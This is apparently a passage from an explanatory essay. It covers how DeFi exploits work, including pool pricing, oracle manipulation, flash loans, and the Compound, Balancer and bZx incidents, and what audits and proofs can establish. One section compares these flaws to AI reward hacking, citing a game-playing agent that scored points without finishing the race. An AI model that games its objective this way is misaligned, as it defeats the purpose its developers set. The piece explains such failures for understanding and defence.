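# What decentralized finance exploits reveal about conflict among automated agents

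## How automated finance on blockchains works

Decentralized finance, or DeFi, is a set of exchanges, lenders and investment funds that run as programs on public blockchains. A blockchain is a ledger kept in identical copies on many computers, which add to it by agreement, so no single company controls it. People use DeFi to swap currencies, borrow against their holdings and earn interest on deposits, much as they would through a bank or broker. A program holds the money and applies its rules to anyone who sends it a valid instruction, and many of the senders are also programs.

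DeFi users have lost billions of dollars since 2016, mostly in episodes that left a public record of which account did what, and in what order. These episodes are of interest beyond finance because they provide one of the few detailed histories of open conflict between automated parties, and because few other settings have had automated traders with opposed interests compete for real money for so long. Developers have now begun to entrust money to AI agents, systems in which a language model chooses and carries out its own steps.

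### From a transaction to a block

DeFi is built from smart contracts, which are programs that sit on a blockchain, hold assets and run exactly as written whenever somebody calls them. A protocol is a set of smart contracts that together offer one service, such as an exchange or a lender. Ethereum, a blockchain that opened in 2015, is the largest host of these protocols. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on DeFi (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2022), reports that Ethereum held 57% of all assets in DeFi protocols at the market's peak in December 2021, when the total passed $253 billion.

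A user uses a contract by sending a transaction, which is a signed instruction such as "swap these coins" or "repay that loan". The signature is made with the user's private key, a secret number that is the only proof of ownership. Anyone who has the key can move the money, and nobody can reset it. The transaction also includes a fee in the blockchain's own currency, which pays for the computation and a place in the ledger.

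In the basic design, the transaction then waits in the mempool, where anyone can see it before it takes effect. Validators, the participants that propose and confirm blocks of transactions, choose from those waiting there. On Ethereum, a new block appears about every twelve seconds. According to *SoK*, a history of the contest over transaction order (Mancino and Sevim, 2026), validators typically favor the transactions that pay most, but they can choose which to include and in what order. Traders can also send a transaction privately to the block's producer, in which case the public first sees it when it is already in the ledger. Older studies refer to miners, who competed by computation for the right to produce Ethereum's blocks until September 2022.

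Zhou and colleagues describe the effect of a transaction with a function, T(s, tx) → s′, where s is the state of the whole system (every balance and every contract's data), tx is the transaction, and s′ is the resulting state. A block of a hundred transactions applies T a hundred times, each time to the state produced by the previous transaction. The function is deterministic, so the same transaction on the same state gives the same outcome on every computer. However, the outcome of two transactions may depend on their order.

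A single transaction can bundle many steps across several contracts, and it is atomic, meaning that either all the steps take effect or none do. If the last of ten steps fails, every balance returns to what it was before the first, and the sender loses only the fee. Banks offer nothing quite like this, and many features unique to DeFi depend on it.

### An exchange that runs on a formula

A stock exchange matches buyers with sellers. Many DeFi exchanges, of which Uniswap is the best known, replace the matching with a pool of two assets and a rule for pricing one in terms of the other. Liquidity providers, people who deposit both assets in return for a share of the trading fees, fill the pool. The classic rule is

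x · y = k

where x and y are the amounts of the two assets in the pool and k is a number that a trade must leave unchanged, fees aside.

Suppose a pool holds 10 tokens and 1,000 stablecoins, which their issuers aim to keep worth one dollar each. Then k is 10,000, and the price of a very small purchase is y/x, or 100 dollars per token. If a trader buys 2 tokens, 8 remain, so the pool must end up with 10,000 / 8 = 1,250 stablecoins, and the trader must pay 250. The average price is 125 dollars per token, and the price for the next small purchase is 1,250 / 8 = 156.25 dollars.

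In general, a buyer who takes a fraction f of the tokens in a pool with starting price p pays an average of p / (1 − f) per token and raises the pool's price to p / (1 − f)². In the example, f is one fifth. If the pool had held 1,000 tokens and 100,000 dollar coins, the same purchase would have cost about 200.40 dollar coins and moved the price from 100 to 100.40. The larger the pool, the more money it takes to move the price, so quite modest sums can move the price in a small pool.

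The example also shows why order matters. If two traders each want 2 tokens from the small pool, the first pays 250 dollar coins. The second then buys from a pool of 8 tokens and 1,250 dollar coins and pays 416.67. Traders can set a worst acceptable price for an order, so that the transaction fails if the price is any worse, but they cannot choose their place in the block.

After the first purchase, the token's price is 156.25 in the pool and still 100 everywhere else. The contract cannot detect the difference, but traders can profit by correcting it. Anyone can buy 2 tokens elsewhere for 200, sell them to the pool for 250 and keep 50, which is exactly what the first buyer overpaid. The pool then holds 10 tokens and 1,000 dollar coins again. Real pools charge a fee on each trade, commonly 0.3%, so the correction stops slightly before the prices match. Buying in one place to sell in another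 is called arbitrage, and this kind of exchange depends on it to keep its prices in line with prices elsewhere.

### Loans, outside prices and votes

Lending protocols make loans without credit checks and cannot enforce repayment in court, so they require collateral worth more than the loan. Suppose the same token trades at 100 dollars, and a borrower deposits two tokens and borrows 120 dollar coins under a rule that the debt may not exceed 75% of the collateral's value. The debt starts at 60% of that value. If the token falls below 80 dollars, the loan breaks the rule, and the contract lets anyone repay some or all of the debt in exchange for collateral at a small discount. This forced sale is called a liquidation, and the discount rewards whoever carries it out. If the token falls below 60 dollars before anyone acts, the collateral is worth less than the 120 dollars owed. The loan is then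 bad debt, and the protocol or its depositors bear the loss.

All of this depends on the lending contract having a price, but code on a blockchain can read only what is already on that blockchain. Protocols therefore rely on oracles, sources that supply smart contracts with outside facts, usually prices. Some oracles bring in prices from conventional exchanges. Others read the current ratio in a pool, which is cheap and needs no outside party. However, in a pool as small as the one above, a single purchase can raise the reading from 100 to 156.25.

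A flash loan is an uncollateralized loan that the borrower must repay within the same atomic transaction. It has no counterpart in ordinary banking. The borrower takes the money, uses it in other protocols and returns it with interest, all in that transaction. If the repayment fails, the other steps fail too, and the ledger shows no loan. The lender therefore runs no risk of default and doesn't need to know who is borrowing. Zhou and colleagues note that flash loans give traders with little capital access to billions of dollars, which is as useful to an attacker who briefly needs a large sum as to an arbitrageur who has found a price gap.

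Protocols also call one another. Zhou and colleagues give the example of Alpha Homora and Harvest Finance, two investment protocols that build on Uniswap's pools and on Compound, a lender. Developers value this because they can reuse existing services in new ones without asking permission. It also means a wrong price in one protocol becomes an input to several others, sometimes within the same transaction.

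In many protocols, a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) can change the rules. Its members vote with tokens, and code often carries out the results. A holder of 10% of the voting tokens has 10% of the votes, and the tokens can be bought like any others. Some protocols also give them to liquidity providers as a reward. Many add a timelock, a mandatory delay before an approved change takes effect, so that users who dislike the change can leave first. The word "decentralized" can mislead. Zhou and colleagues point out that a working protocol may also have operators who can upgrade its code or freeze it, and an ordinary website through which most people reach it.

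### Bots and AI agents

Much of the activity in these markets comes from bots, which are programs that trade by rules their owners wrote. Arbitrage bots watch for price gaps like the one in the example. Mancino and Sevim cite a count of 292,606 arbitrage cycles on a single version of Uniswap, with revenue of more than 34,429 ether, Ethereum's currency. Liquidation bots watch loans and step in when collateral falls too low. Both kinds act just after an event creates an opening, and both help the protocols, because without them pool prices would drift and bad debt would build up.

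A sandwich bot profits at another trader's expense. It finds a large pending purchase in the mempool, buys just before it and sells just after. The bot's purchase raises the price the victim pays, and the bot keeps part of the difference. This is a form of front-running, which means seeing a pending transaction and getting one's own executed before it. Maximal extractable value (MEV) is the profit available from choosing which transactions enter a block and in what order.

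An arbitrage bot follows rules its owner set in advance for what counts as an opportunity and how to act on it. The owner of an AI agent instead gives it a goal and some tools, and a language model works out the steps, possibly including steps the owner never considered. Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, a survey of 317 works, stresses that language models are badly suited to this setting. Their output can vary between runs on identical input, and people can manipulate it through the text the models read, while a blockchain executes each instruction exactly and cannot reverse it. An error that might produce a wrong weather report in an ordinary web service can cause a permanent loss in a signed transaction.

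The line between bots and AI agents is not always sharp, since a bot's owner can have a language model write its rules, and an AI agent can set up a bot and leave it running. But the early DeFi incidents involve people and bots, and almost never AI agents. Their relevance to AI agents depends on which features of a conflict come from the market's rules and which come from how the participants make decisions.

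### What makes the record useful

In social science, a natural experiment is an event that researchers did not arrange but that lets them compare outcomes almost as if they had. DeFi's history has several features of one. Anyone can create a protocol, trade in it or attack it, so the participants were not selected for a study or told to behave well. Real money is also at stake. EconoTimes' *DeFi TVL Drops 1.8% as Weekly Changes Split Across Major Protocols* (2026) puts the assets in DeFi protocols at $87.8 billion on 26 October 2026, which is well below the 2021 peak but still a large sum for public programs to hold.

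The evidence is also unusually complete. Zhou and colleagues call it a "transparent, broad, timestamped, and nonrepudiable dataset" of million-dollar security incidents, and say their field never had one before. On a public blockchain, anyone can inspect the compiled code of every contract and each transaction that touched it, whereas banks tend to say little about thefts they suffer. When Zhou and colleagues compared compiled code with that from known incidents, they found 31 vulnerable contracts and 23 attack contracts that matched exactly. Such copying would be very hard to demonstrate in most industries.

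Because the function T is deterministic, a researcher can replay an attack. Running the same transactions from the state just before the attack gives the same result, and leaving one out shows what the others would have done to the balances. This isolates the mechanical effect of a single transaction more precisely than economists usually can. A replay cannot show how other traders would have reacted without that transaction, because their responses depend on what they saw.

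### How much has gone missing

The survey by Zhou and colleagues is still the natural baseline. They collected 181 incidents on Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain, another large blockchain, between 30 April 2018 and 30 April 2022, and estimated the total loss at $3.24 billion or more. They define an incident as a series of actions that results in an unexpected financial loss for users, liquidity providers, speculators or operators, so they count accidents as well as attacks.

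They sort the causes by the layer of the system that failed. The weakness was rarely in the network that carries messages or in the process validators use to reach agreement. Most vulnerabilities were in the other three layers. In the smart contract layer, the fault is a coding mistake, such as faulty arithmetic or a missing check on who may call a function. In the protocol layer, the code may work as intended, but the design is unsafe, often because it trusts another protocol too much, and the attack can look more like market manipulation than hacking. The auxiliary layer covers everything around the contracts, including stolen keys, outside price feeds, phishing, and back doors left by a project's own developers.

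The causes were mixed. The most common type was the price oracle attack, at 15% of incidents, followed by what the survey calls permissionless interactions, at 10.5%, which arise because a protocol will interact with contracts that anyone may have written. Zhou and colleagues also reviewed 77 academic papers and 30 audit reports, and few of the papers dealt with either type. Researchers had concentrated on flaws inside one program while attackers were profiting from interactions between programs. The survey also found that 56% of the attacks did not happen in a single atomic transaction, which gave defenders some time to respond.

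Figures for later years come mainly from security and analytics firms, which count different things. Immunefi's *The Ecosystem Vulnerability Scoreboard* covers only DeFi protocols and leaves out frauds and the failures of centralized exchanges, which are companies that hold customers' coins. TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* (2026) and the running tally in DefiLlama's *Crypto Hacks* (2026) cover hacks across all of crypto. The Block, a trade publication, reports two more totals, one from the analytics firm Chainalysis in *Crypto hacks hit $3.4 billion in 2025, attacks on individual wallets rise* and one from the auditor QuillAudits in *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* (2026).

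| Source | Period | Scope | Incidents | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | April 2018 to April 2022 | DeFi on two blockchains | 181 | at least $3.24 billion |
| Immunefi | 2022 | DeFi protocols | – | $2.62 billion |
| Immunefi | 2024 | DeFi protocols | – | $534 million |
| Immunefi | 2025 | DeFi protocols | – | $680 million |
| Chainalysis, in The Block | 2025 | All crypto, with personal wallets | – | $3.4 billion |
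| QuillAudits, in The Block | January to June 2026 | DeFi | 87 | $935.3 million |
| TRM Labs | January to June 2026 | All crypto | 207 | $972 million |
| DefiLlama | 1 January to 6 December 2026 | All crypto | 383 | $8.855 billion |

The rows differ in scope, so they do not form a single series. In 2025 the broad count is five times the DeFi count. Firms also define incidents differently. For the second quarter of 2026, TRM Labs reported 123 hacks and DefiLlama (2026) reported 99 in its newsletter, though both called the quarter a record.

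In Immunefi's figures, losses fell sharply after 2022 and their causes changed. Flash loan attacks made up 54% of DeFi losses in 2020 and under 1% in 2025. Bridges, services that move assets from one blockchain to another, went from 73% of losses in 2022 to 3%. By 2025, 89% of losses came from largely unique flaws in the logic of particular protocols. Immunefi sells security services to these protocols and has an interest in concluding that defenses work, but it uses DefiLlama's data, and the drop is too steep to be explained by how the data is presented. The decline suggests that developers learn to stop an attack once they have seen it often enough. Meanwhile, attackers have turned to smaller targets and hit more of them. TRM Labs recorded 83 hacks in the first half of 2025 and 207 in the same period a year later, with a median loss of about $219,000.

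One theft accounts for over 70% of the 2026 total. On 29 October, attackers took about $6.36 billion from Binance, the largest centralized exchange, across 20 blockchains in roughly 20 minutes. Martin (2026) reports in *Binance hit by record $6.3 billion crypto hack, scrambles to freeze funds* that the company's first findings pointed to an engineer's compromised laptop, through which the intruder could submit withdrawals, and that the company saw no sign of a leaked private key. The failure happened inside a company, although the coins moved on public blockchains. Without the Binance theft, the year's losses up to 6 December come to about $2.5 billion, which still covers far more than DeFi.

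### Limits of the record

Much of the stolen money has little to do with conflict between programs. TRM Labs counted 207 hacks in the first half of 2026, of which 125 exploited smart contracts. But 76% of the money was stolen in the 15% of incidents where attackers gained access to keys, credentials or the systems that sign transactions. Two thefts in April, from the DeFi protocols Drift and KelpDAO, made up $577 million of the $972 million stolen, and TRM Labs attributes both to North Korea. Both would count as "DeFi hacks", although neither was primarily a case of one trading program exploiting another.

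November 2026 looks similar. Rivas (2026), in *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November*, reports a count by the security firm CertiK in which 11 wallet breaches took $207.6 million of the month's $268.2 million, while 34 exploits took $21.5 million. A $133 million attack on a French bank, Crédit Mutuel Arkéa, inflates the wallet total. It must be counted there because all the other categories add up to only $60.6 million. Without the bank, wallet breaches still account for $74.6 million of $135.2 million, or 55%. Dollar totals are therefore a poor measure of how dangerous automated interaction is, and the individual incidents, sorted by mechanism, are better evidence.

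The public record of attacks is also incomplete. Small losses may be mistaken for bad trades, and an attacker can test a plan on a private copy of the blockchain and drop it if it fails, leaving no trace on the public ledger. The record therefore overstates how often attacks succeed, and it cannot be used to calculate how often sound protocols stop them. Nor were rules assigned to protocols at random. A lender with a weak oracle may also have had a hasty team and no audit, so its collapse alone does not show which of these mattered most.

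Accounts carry no names, so a hundred of them may belong to one person or to a hundred rivals. Some attackers may still be identifiable, because Zhou and colleagues found 33 who had withdrawn funds directly from centralized exchanges, which may know their customers' identities. For most accounts, observers can see on the ledger what someone did but have to infer why.

Finally, people write and update the bots. When a sandwich bot loses money to a new trick, its owner switches it off and improves its rules, which takes hours or weeks. Much of the apparent adaptation among bots is therefore done by their owners, who worry about prison and reputation. An AI agent that revised its own strategy between one block and the next would remove that delay, and past incidents involving hand-written bots can't show how the market would behave without it.

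## Programs that follow their rules and lose the money

According to Immunefi, flaws in protocols' own logic caused most DeFi losses in 2025. In these cases the blockchain correctly executes the contract's instructions, but those instructions permit something their programmers didn't intend.

### Where intention and behavior part

Developers start with a goal for a program, for example that a lender should reward its users. They turn the goal into a specification, a written statement of what the program should do in each case, and then into code. The code also depends on things that the developers make assumptions about but do not control, such as the compiler that translates it, the price feeds it reads and the contracts it calls.

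Failures can come from what people want, the specification, the code or the environment. People may want things that conflict, such as a timelock to hold back bad changes and quick repairs when something breaks. A specification can misstate what people want, so even perfect code produces the wrong result. Code can depart from a sound specification because of a one-character mistake. Even when all three are right, a program can fail because the environment differs from what the developers assumed.

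Curve, an exchange for coins of similar value, lost money to a compiler bug in July 2023. Its developers had written a lock into their pools so that nobody could enter one function while another was still running. The source code was correct, but three versions of the compiler for Vyper, the language they used, mishandled such locks, and the compiled program did not enforce this one. *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* (2026) puts the loss from three pools that ran this program at about $37 million. The program had gone onto the blockchain in July 2021, less than three days after the release of the compiler version used to build it, and the flaw was publicly visible for the next two years.

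KelpDAO's loss of about $292 million in April 2026 also began outside its contracts. Its bridge accepted a message from another blockchain once a single outside service had confirmed it. Anyone who controlled that service could forge a message and release the bridge's whole reserve, then $1.07 billion. Runtime Verification, a company that sells mathematical checks of contracts, argues that building a formal model would have required the team to list the service as a component and ask what would happen if it failed.

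### Stating what must stay true

An invariant is a condition that should hold after every transaction. In the notation of Zhou and colleagues, T(s, tx) is the state that transaction tx produces from state s. To establish that a condition I holds in every state the system can reach, it is enough to show two things:

I(s₀) is true, where s₀ is the starting state

for every state s and transaction tx, if I(s) is true, then I(T(s, tx)) is true

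For a lender, the natural invariant is solvency. Let C be the cash it holds and L the total it owes depositors. Borrower i owes Dᵢ and has deposited qᵢ tokens of collateral, each with price p. The lender is solvent if

C + Σ min(Dᵢ, p·qᵢ) ≥ L

The condition uses the minimum because a loan is worth no more than the debt and, if the borrower doesn't repay, no more than the collateral. Suppose depositors put in 1,000 dollar coins and the lender's only loan is 120 coins against two tokens, leaving it with 880 coins. At a token price of 100, the left side is 880 + 120 = 1,000, and the condition holds. At a price of 50, it is 880 + 100 = 980, and the lender is 20 coins short.

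Careful coding can guarantee only part of this. A programmer can make sure that cash plus recorded debts always covers deposits, since every loan moves the same amount from cash to debts. But p comes from outside the lender's code, so a market crash or a manipulated price can break solvency even when the code has no mistakes. Some failures are simpler. At the lender Euler in 2023, one function lacked a check on collateral.

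The condition also leaves out a lot, including reward tokens, so a lender can remain solvent while giving away a large sum in those tokens.

### Compound's reward error

Compound, one of the largest lenders, lost money while following its rules in 2021. It had paid its users in COMP, its voting token, since June 2020, and split each market's rewards equally between lenders and borrowers. The code followed this rule, but the rule did not serve its purpose well. According to Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards* (2021), people could borrow a token backed by bitcoin at an effectively negative interest rate, because the rewards exceeded the interest.

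Tyler Loewen, a community developer, wrote an update that would let voters set separate COMP reward rates for lenders and borrowers. Loewen's proposal, *Split COMP rewards distribution and bug fixes*, responded to a request that Compound's grants program listed at $100,000. Several community members checked the code. Rekt, a site that documents DeFi losses, notes that Compound Labs, which first built the protocol, was credited with reviewing it. Token holders approved the proposal by 729,781 votes to none, and it took effect on 29 September.

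The error was in the way the contract started a user's record. For each market, the contract keeps an index, which is a running total of the COMP earned per unit deposited or borrowed. For each user, it keeps the value of that index when it last calculated the user's rewards. It then owes the user

balance × (market's index − user's index)

Suppose the index in every market starts at 1,000. Someone who deposited in a market before the reward system reached it has no record there. The contract reads the missing record as 0, so it must first set it to 1,000. The new code did this only if the market's index was greater than 1,000, but in a market that had not yet paid any rewards, the index was exactly 1,000. The contract therefore skipped the step and multiplied the user's balance by 1,000 instead of zero. Rekt reports that Kurt Barry traced the accident to two places where the code used ">"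 instead of ">=".

The update was meant to correct a specification that didn't match what was intended, but the update's code didn't match the specification. As a result, users in six markets could claim far too much COMP through the ordinary claim function, though depositors' money was never at risk. Many of these users may just have been lucky, and the Tally Newsletter, which covers votes in DAOs, doubted that the event counted as a hack.

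Developers noticed the error within hours, but nobody could switch the payments off. Any fix had to go through review, a vote and a timelock, which together took seven days. Compound had this delay so that nobody could rush a malicious change through, but it applied to repairs too. The faulty contract held about 280,000 COMP when the update took effect, and a reserve kept sending it more, until about 480,000 were at risk. Roughly two fifths of the COMP at risk arrived after the error was live, when an emergency switch could have stopped the transfers.

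The voters also disagreed about what they wanted. A proposal to suspend all rewards appeared within hours and won by 1,045,810 votes to 162,221, but it would have caused transactions to fail in other protocols that claimed COMP automatically for their users. Index Coop's *[MGC Decision] COMP-63 & COMP-64*, a discussion by a voting group, describes the choice as "between a rock and a hard place". The proposer cancelled the suspension on 6 October. A narrower fix that let other protocols keep claiming COMP passed without opposition and took effect on 8 October, nine days after the faulty update, according to Compound Digest's *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021), though Blockworks gives the date as 9 October.

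Robert Leshner, Compound's founder, first threatened users who kept the money. Fortune (2021) reports that two hours later he called this a "bone-headed" approach and appealed to their goodwill. By mid-October, users had returned about 163,000 COMP and left another 130,000 unclaimed, while about 200,000, worth some $60 million, were still missing. Loewen then proposed that the contract record what each overpaid user owed, but only for bookkeeping, as it had no means of collecting the debts.

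### Balancer's rounding error

On 3 November 2025, attackers took more than $120 million from the exchange Balancer and from copies of it that other teams ran. The flaw they exploited was four years old, and four audit firms had reviewed parts of the code.

The affected pools hold assets that trade at a known rate, such as ether and a token that represents ether on deposit with validators. The deposit earns interest, so each token is worth slightly more than one ether. The contract therefore multiplies amounts by an exchange rate before calculating a price. Ethereum's contracts handle only whole numbers, so the contract must round the result up or down. Certora, a company that verifies contracts, reported that by April 2025 rounding mistakes, often of a single unit, had cost DeFi protocols over $100 million.

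The usual rule is to round in the protocol's favor. *NumScout* (2025), a study of numerical defects in contracts, explains that the right direction therefore depends on what the number is for. When a trader asks to take out an exact amount, the contract should round that amount up before it calculates the charge. Balancer's code rounded it down, and the trader paid slightly too little.

Suppose the exchange rate is 1.05. A trader who takes out 1,000,019 units should pay for 1,050,019.95, but the contract rounds this down to 1,050,019. The pool undercharges by 0.95 of a unit, or about 0.00009%. A trader who takes out 19 units should pay for 19.95, but the contract rounds this down to 19, as if the exchange rate were 1. The undercharge is again 0.95 of a unit, but that is now 4.8% of the amount. Rounding down never loses a full unit, so for an amount n and a rate r the relative error is below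 1/(r·n). One ether is 10¹⁸ units, so on a trade of that size the error is less than one part in a billion billion.

Balancer's developers knew about the rounding. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), of the auditor OpenZeppelin, quote a code comment that describes its expected impact as "minimal". In an early version of the comment, the developers added that there would be no error unless somebody replaced the function that supplied the multiplier. This was true at the time, because the multiplier only adjusted for tokens with different numbers of decimal places, and a whole number times a power of ten is still a whole number. In July 2021, developers replaced the function in one type of pool with one that included exchange rates. In September they did the same in two more, including the type that later suffered most of the attacks. A later version of the comment omits the warning.

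The word "minimal" was also based on the assumption that pools would hold substantial balances. Balancer had set a minimum pool size, but it acknowledged in its preliminary report, quoted in SecurityWeek's *DeFi Protocol Balancer Starts Recovering Funds Stolen in $128 Million Heist*, that the design of these pools still let balances fall to extremely low levels. The code did what its comment described, but it failed because two assumptions behind the comment no longer held.

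Certora noticed the attack about half an hour after it began and found the cause within three hours. Balancer paused the pools it could, but many were so old that their pause period had expired. The Block's *Balancer plans to distribute $8 million in recovered funds* (2025) puts the loss at $128.6 million, with roughly $28 million salvaged. BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026), which includes the copies, puts it at over $125 million, with about $45 million reportedly recovered.

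Many depositors did not return to Balancer after the attack. Cointelegraph's *Balancer Labs shuts down 4 months after $100M+ exploit, protocol to continue* (2026) reports that deposits fell from $800 million in October 2025 to $158 million by the following March. Balancer Labs, the company behind the protocol, then announced it would close. Its founder, Fernando Martinelli, cited legal exposure from the attack. But the company also had no revenue, and deposits had fallen far below their 2021 peak of $3.3 billion even before the attack.

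### What audits, tests and proofs establish

Balancer had hired four audit firms, and three of them have published accounts of what they checked, including Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) and Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025).

| Date | Firm | What it reviewed | Bearing on the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to March 2021 | OpenZeppelin | Original pools and the central vault | Multiplier did not yet include exchange rates |
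| April 2021 | Trail of Bits | An early version of the code | Flaw not yet present; similar rounding errors found |
| August to September 2021 | OpenZeppelin | Changes to one pool type and its mathematics | New pool types out of scope |
| October 2021 | Trail of Bits | One of the new pool types | Rounding problem reported, "undetermined severity" |
| September 2022 | Trail of Bits | The pool type later attacked | Mathematics library out of scope |
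| 2022 | Certora | Stable pools, partly by proof | No property covered rounding |

The firms wrote these accounts after a public failure, and each had reason to stress the limits of its assignment. But they agree on the cause, and two of them admit shortcomings that those limits don't explain. Trail of Bits says it reported the same vulnerability in 2021 but couldn't tell whether it was exploitable. Certora says its proofs were too weak to catch the error.

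An audit establishes that skilled people read a particular version of certain files and reported what they found. This is valuable, and OpenZeppelin says it has found more than 700 critical and high-severity flaws before release, though nobody knows how many it missed. But an audit does not cover code that developers add later, and auditors need a specification to compare the code with. When OpenZeppelin (2020) reviewed Compound's original reward system, it did not report one behavior as an issue because it "ultimately complies with the specification". That was sensible, but it shows how much an audit depends on the specification. After the reward error, Compound's voters approved a long-term partnership with the same firm, which OpenZeppelin (2022) describes as covering selected proposals. At least for those proposals, this reduces the problem of code changing between audits.

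Tests run the program and compare the results with what the developers expect. Trail of Bits recommends tests that reach every line of code, but a line that works for some inputs can fail for others. It also recommends mutation testing, in which a tool makes small deliberate changes to the program and checks whether any test then fails. One standard change is swapping ">" for ">=". If every test still passes, no test properly checks what happens when the two numbers are equal, which was the case that cost Compound its tokens.

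Fuzzing goes further than hand-written tests by generating large numbers of inputs and sequences of calls and checking whether any break an invariant. Trail of Bits found rounding errors this way in April 2021. Even a million successful runs don't prove that a program has no flaws. Someone must also judge whether a one-unit error matters, and in 2021 few people in the industry thought it did. That changed after a rounding flaw emptied the lender Hundred Finance in 2023 and attackers used the same flaw against Sonne Finance in 2024.

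Formal verification uses mathematical proof to cover every input. The user states a property, and a tool either proves that the contract always satisfies it, finds a case where it does not, or fails to reach an answer because the problem is too complex. In 2022 Certora proved that users' shares in a Balancer pool never add up to more than the total supply of shares, and that nobody can create new shares without a corresponding increase in the pool's assets.

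Suppose a pool has 1,000 coins and 100 shares, so each share is worth 10 coins. A faulty trade lets someone take 100 coins for nothing, which leaves each share worth only 9 coins. The shares still add up to the total supply and nobody has created new ones, so both invariants hold. Proving an invariant shows that the system can never reach a state that violates it, but doesn't rule out bad states that satisfy it.

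A stronger property would have excluded this one. If A is the pool's assets and S the number of shares, then for every transaction that takes state s to state s′,

A(s′) / S(s′) ≥ A(s) / S(s)

so that no transaction can lower the value of a share. Certora names this as one of two properties that would have caught the flaw. The other is that swapping one token for another and back should never yield a profit, which matters because small errors can build up over a sequence of trades. But Certora identified both with hindsight, and no tool can certify that a list of properties includes everything the users care about.

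A proof is also about a simplified model of the program. Certora had replaced some of the pool's mathematics with simpler functions to make its proofs manageable, and it says this can hide small rounding errors. Parts of Balancer's next version were too complex for Certora's tool, so the company proved the round-trip rule on simplified pools and added tests. Trail of Bits confirmed that this version did not have the flaw.

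The Curve case shows the same limit at the level of the compiler, since a proof about source code assumes that the compiler translates it correctly. *Verifying deployed bytecode* avoids this assumption by working on the compiled program. It proves that in a Curve pool built with a corrected compiler, while a function that changes the pool's balances holds the lock, nobody can enter any function the lock protects, whatever other contracts do. The proof still assumes that a certain scrambling function never produces exactly zero while the pool runs, though nobody expects it to produce zero.

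### How far trained AI systems are similar

AI researchers call it specification gaming, or reward hacking, when a system satisfies its stated objective but misses the purpose behind it. In 2016, OpenAI trained a program to score points in a boat-racing game. The program learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and outscored human players without finishing the race.

DeFi is a close parallel if we compare the contract to the game's scoring rule and the traders to the program that learned to play. Compound's original rule paid people to borrow, so some of them borrowed to collect the payment. In both settings, the people who write a rule have ordinary cases in mind, while whoever profits from it has reason to look for unusual ones. Ordinary trading might never have brought a Balancer pool close to empty, but attackers had every reason to drain one that far. Tests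 of typical use will therefore underestimate how often a flaw matters, whether in a contract or a training objective.

Compound's users left unclaimed or returned almost 60% of the COMP at risk, whereas an optimizer would have kept more. This is weak evidence of generosity, because some users may not have noticed the money and others may have feared the law. But they had concerns besides the reward, and a system trained only to maximize a score has no such concerns unless its developers build them into the score or another part of the training.

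The parallel fails because a contract does not learn from experience. Balancer's faulty function was the same in 2025 as in 2021, and only the attackers had improved. In AI training, the search for high scores changes the model itself, because each round reinforces whatever behavior earned them. A faulty objective can therefore leave the model with habits that persist when it is not being scored.

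This makes AI models harder to repair. Once the fix to Compound's contract took effect, the overpayments stopped with the next transaction, and anyone could read the new code to see why. An AI developer who corrects a training objective still has a model shaped by the old one, and has to train it further and then test whether its behavior has changed, because there is no line of code to inspect. It is also unclear what a proof about a model would have to show. Solvency can be written as one inequality, but nobody has written a comparable formula for honesty or for doing what a user meant.

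## Prices that an attacker can move

A DeFi lender whose code is correct can still lose its deposits if someone else can briefly set the price of its collateral. This is often possible because many oracles take their prices from markets where anyone can trade, including people who want to borrow.

### When a false price pays

Manipulating a price is profitable when an attacker can gain more from the false price than it costs to create. In the earlier example, a pool holds 10 tokens and 1,000 dollar coins, and buying 2 tokens raises the price from 100 to 156.25. Here, a lender uses the pool's price and lends up to 75% of a token's value.

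If other traders correct the pool before the buyer can sell back to it, the buyer is 50 coins worse off. In general, multiplying the price by m in a pool that holds y dollar coins costs

y · (√m − 1)² / √m

At the false price, the lender offers 75% of 156.25, or 117.19 coins, against a token that is really worth 100. A borrower who never repays gains 17.19 coins per token. If λ is the share of the collateral's value that the lender will lend and p is the true price, the gain per token is

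(λm − 1) · p

When λ is 75%, an attacker gains nothing unless the false price is more than a third above the true one. At a false price of 156.25, three tokens of collateral bring in enough to cover the 50-coin cost, and a hundred tokens bring in 1,719 coins.

The cost of moving a price depends on the size of the pool, while the attacker's gain depends on how much the lender will lend. A lender can therefore become unsafe without any change to its code if its deposits grow or liquidity providers leave the pool.

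Flash loans removed the need for capital, since anyone could borrow the money for both the purchase and the collateral. Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2020) report in *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit* that Aave, a large lender, had over $1 billion available for flash loans in September 2020 at a fee of 0.09%. Flash loans also made it easier to avoid the loss on the pool, because nobody else can trade in the middle of an atomic transaction. The attacker can sell the tokens back at the raised price, which reduces the cost in the example from 50 coins to between 1 and 2 in fees.

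Most flash loans are harmless. Qin and colleagues counted 5,616 on Aave between January and September 2020, mainly for arbitrage and liquidations. But flash loans were prominent in early attacks. *Flash Crash for Cash* (Oosthoek, 2021) examined 20 early DeFi incidents, including some flaws that researchers reported before anyone stole money. Ten incidents combined several protocols, and nine of those were oracle attacks that used or could have used a flash loan. *Security Analysis of DeFi* (2022) lists seven flash loan attacks from October 2020 to April 2022 with total losses of $647 million, although in at least one the attacker used the loan to win a vote rather than to move a price.

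Blocking flash loans would not solve the problem. Oosthoek points out that to resist them completely, a protocol would also have to refuse large orders from people trading with their own money.

### The bZx incidents

bZx was a lender that also let customers trade with borrowed money. It lost money twice in four days in February 2020, and Qin and colleagues reconstructed both incidents from the ledger.

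On 15 February, a trader put up 1,300 ether for a leveraged bet that ether would fall against bitcoin. bZx added over 4,300 ether of its depositors' money and spent the total, 5,638 ether, in a Uniswap pool that held only 2,818. Under the pool's pricing formula, an order twice the size of the ether reserve pays an average of three times the starting price. bZx paid 109.79 ether for each bitcoin-backed token, compared with 36.55 before the trade. The trader had already used a flash loan to borrow the same tokens elsewhere, and sold them into the pool while the price was inflated.

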